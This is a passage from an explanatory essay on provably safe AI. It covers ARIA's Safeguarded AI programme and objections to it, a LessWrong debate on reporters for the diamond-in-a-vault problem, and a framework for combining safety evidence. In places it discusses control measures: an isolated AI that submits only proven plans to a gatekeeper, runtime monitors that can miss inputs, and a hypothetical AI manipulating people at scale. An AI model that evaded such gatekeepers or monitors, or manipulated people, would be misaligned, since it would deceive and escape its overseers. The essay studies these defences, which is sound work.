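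This is why David Dalrymple regards a compositional framework for world models as potentially the hard part of AI safety. He expects current verification methods to scale badly and wants powerful AI to help search for proofs. Such a search can combine arguments about separate parts only if a common framework defines what it means to put the parts together. He once gave his overall plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

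### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this framework through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann calls the framework a "meta-ontology". It is a common language for expressing and combining models, whether they are differential equations, Markov processes or circuit diagrams, rather than a list of classes like the ontologies in earlier sections. It also has to represent uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to.

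The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. Its plans have changed considerably:

| Original plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A language and software for world models, specifications and proofs | ARIA has expanded this part and allocated all its funds. |
| £18 million for one organisation to develop AI that works with these tools | ARIA cancelled this part and moved the money to the tools. |
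| AI with guarantees for physical systems such as energy networks | ARIA dropped the second round of funding and now gives priority to cybersecurity. |
| International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that require guarantees | Ammann considers timely agreement less likely. |

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple attributed the cancellation to rapid progress in general-purpose models, which he expected to acquire many of the necessary skills soon without special funding. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that this progress disproved the original plan's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

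The programme has so far delivered mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result of the theory work as a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. By September 2026, some theory projects had closed and others were still running. In April 2026, two funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on applying assume-guarantee reasoning to proofs of stability. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. None of this work has yet produced a deployed AI system with the quantitative guarantee that the programme set out to demonstrate.

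The work on cybersecurity may produce results sooner. In a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team will then attack. HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent. Its verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. But people can specify what an operating system should do much more precisely than what a vision network should recognise.

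DARPA has invited proposals for building high-assurance AI that combines learned components with logical reasoning, according to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026).

### Objections to guaranteed safety

Critics object that a safety proof covers only the model of the world, so a car proved safe under a model that omits fog could still crash in fog. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model need not be exact, as long as the range of outcomes it allows includes what will really happen. For example, the braking model could allow any deceleration from 2 to 8 metres per second squared, which would cover a slippery road. The car might then need 100 metres to stop instead of 25, so it would have to drive more slowly or brake much earlier. Allowing a wider range works for known quantities with uncertain values, but it doesn't cover mechanisms that nobody thought of. The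 Bayesian guardrail described earlier has the same weakness, because it works only if the true theory is among its candidates.

As a second line of defence, Ammann proposes a monitor that checks during use whether observations still fit the model, and a backup controller that can take over if they don't. This is sensible, but the monitor is another detector of unfamiliar inputs and can miss some.

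"Harm" and "cause" are also difficult to formalise, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede. They suggest defining them for particular contexts, or using several specifications at once. Dalrymple has also proposed the more limited aim of specifying the absence of catastrophe and a few bounded tasks instead of everything people value.

Even that may require difficult judgements. One critic asked how a specification could exclude an AI that persuades people of falsehoods on a massive scale, since distinguishing honest persuasion from manipulation seems to require an account of human values. Dalrymple answered that the powerful AI would stay isolated and submit only a plan with a proof, so nobody would have to judge its arguments about values. The world model would also treat human behaviour as largely unpredictable, to steer the search away from plans that depend on propaganda. He acknowledged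 that this doesn't stop someone from deliberately replacing the world model with a detailed model of how people respond to language.

The last major objection is that verification may not scale. Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with the software's size. Grouping similar states reduces the work but loses precision. Dalrymple replies that the result can still be sound if the range of probabilities for each group covers every state in it. The bound may be too loose to be useful, but the gatekeeper would then block the AI's deployment, so the failure would reduce usefulness rather than safety.

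Proofs can also be much easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller halves the error x at every step. Then x² falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that the error shrinks towards zero. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. For a complicated system, a neural network can search for one, while a small, trusted program checks that it falls at every step. A bad search can therefore waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

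These replies make a good case that an honest verifier would fail safely. But a developer whose system doesn't pass can deploy it without a proof, unless rules or customers require one. The lower odds of an international agreement are therefore a more serious setback than any of the technical changes to the programme.

### Can a narrow data set settle what a concept means?

A specification such as "the patient is healthy" uses a human concept, but an AI's world model may use different concepts. Someone has to map one to the other, and an obvious way is to train the mapping on examples. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what would follow if this could be done with a guarantee.

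The standard example is a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what will happen in the vault, and a second program, the reporter, uses the AI's internal calculations to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for a limited set of easy cases. Suppose that some algorithm could always turn such a set into a reporter with two properties:

- **Safety:** It answers "yes" only if the true answer is yes.
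- **Generalisation:** It correctly answers at least one case outside the easy set.

Each property is easy to achieve alone. A reporter that memorises the easy cases and refuses all others is safe, and one that answers at random goes beyond the easy cases. If an algorithm produced a reporter with both properties, people could add its new answers to the data and run the algorithm again. Repeating this would seem to eventually produce a reporter that is right about everything, including strange cases in which the answer depends on what people value. The original data contained only answers to factual questions, and the authors can't see where the information about values would have come from, so they doubt that such an algorithm exists. They hoped to prove this formally but acknowledge that they did not.

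One commenter showed that repeated rounds of improvement need not produce a perfect reporter. Suppose a classifier handles only short texts, and each round extends it to texts with one more blank space at the end. It would improve forever without learning anything about longer texts that end in a word. The authors agreed and suggested requiring each round to solve a fixed share of the remaining cases. If each round solved half, ten rounds would leave fewer than one case in 1,000 unsolved.

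Other commenters objected that repetition can't create information, because every new answer derives from the original data. The authors agree, and say they describe the repetition only to show that the two properties have an absurd consequence. They think the open question is how much can be learned from the original data. They also suggested that if "yes" is only 99% reliable, several reporters with different sensors could be checked against each other. This requires the reporters' errors to be independent, and a commenter replied that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent.

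The most convincing argument against the algorithm came from a commenter and did not depend on repetition. It used the point behind Goodman's riddle, that the same labelled cases can fit different answers to a new case. A safe reporter therefore can't say "yes" to the new case. The authors replied that this reasoning would also prove ordinary learning impossible. But the argument rules out only a guarantee, and a classifier of cats and dogs can work well without one.

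A more hopeful commenter suggested that the reporter doesn't have to resolve every case, since it could answer "ambiguous" when a concept no longer clearly applies, and a planner could choose plans that leave the diamond unambiguously safe. In a separate comment, someone suggested that the easy cases might reveal enough about human values for a reporter to know when to stop. The authors replied with the example of a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. All the organs would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its mirrored molecules would be incompatible with all food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would be harmless, as would moving or rotating the dog. They argued that a reporter would need to know what people value about dogs to treat these cases differently.

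The example is less decisive than it seems, because the starvation is a physical fact that a good predictor could foresee. Anyone who thought to ask "Will the dog be able to eat?" would find out. Still, a reporter must recognise which changes matter in order to stop, or answer "ambiguous", at the right time, and it may not learn this from a small set of labelled dogs.

### Combining separate pieces of evidence

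Developers of most AI systems have no proof that covers the whole system. They have separate results, such as test scores and reports from people who tried to break it. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao (2026) proposes a way to combine these results automatically into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Each result becomes a machine-readable record of the property measured, the method, the value, the evidence and the test conditions. A digital fingerprint ties the record to one version of a model or data set.

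Rules then combine the records. In the paper's illustrative case study, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95%, and its developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80%. The weighted average of 92% is correct for the whole collection, but 80% is more relevant if users ask mainly about the new documents.

For two models that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the paper suggests taking the lower score as a conservative estimate, but the pair's actual score can be lower. For example, if the scores are shares of correct answers and the models never fail on the same input, a pair that succeeds only when both are right scores 0.4. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this error because it combines two results only when one provably implies the other's assumptions. Combining scores is easier, but each rule for doing so relies on an assumption about how failures overlap,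 which someone has to check.

Zhao's framework also keeps collecting evidence after release. In the case study, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%, probably because users have moved to topics that its documents cover poorly. The system alerts the engineers because the rate is above the 3% limit, and restores the previous version because it is also above 4%. This is a practical response to distribution shift when errors are frequent and reversible, but it would come too late for a system whose first error could be catastrophic.
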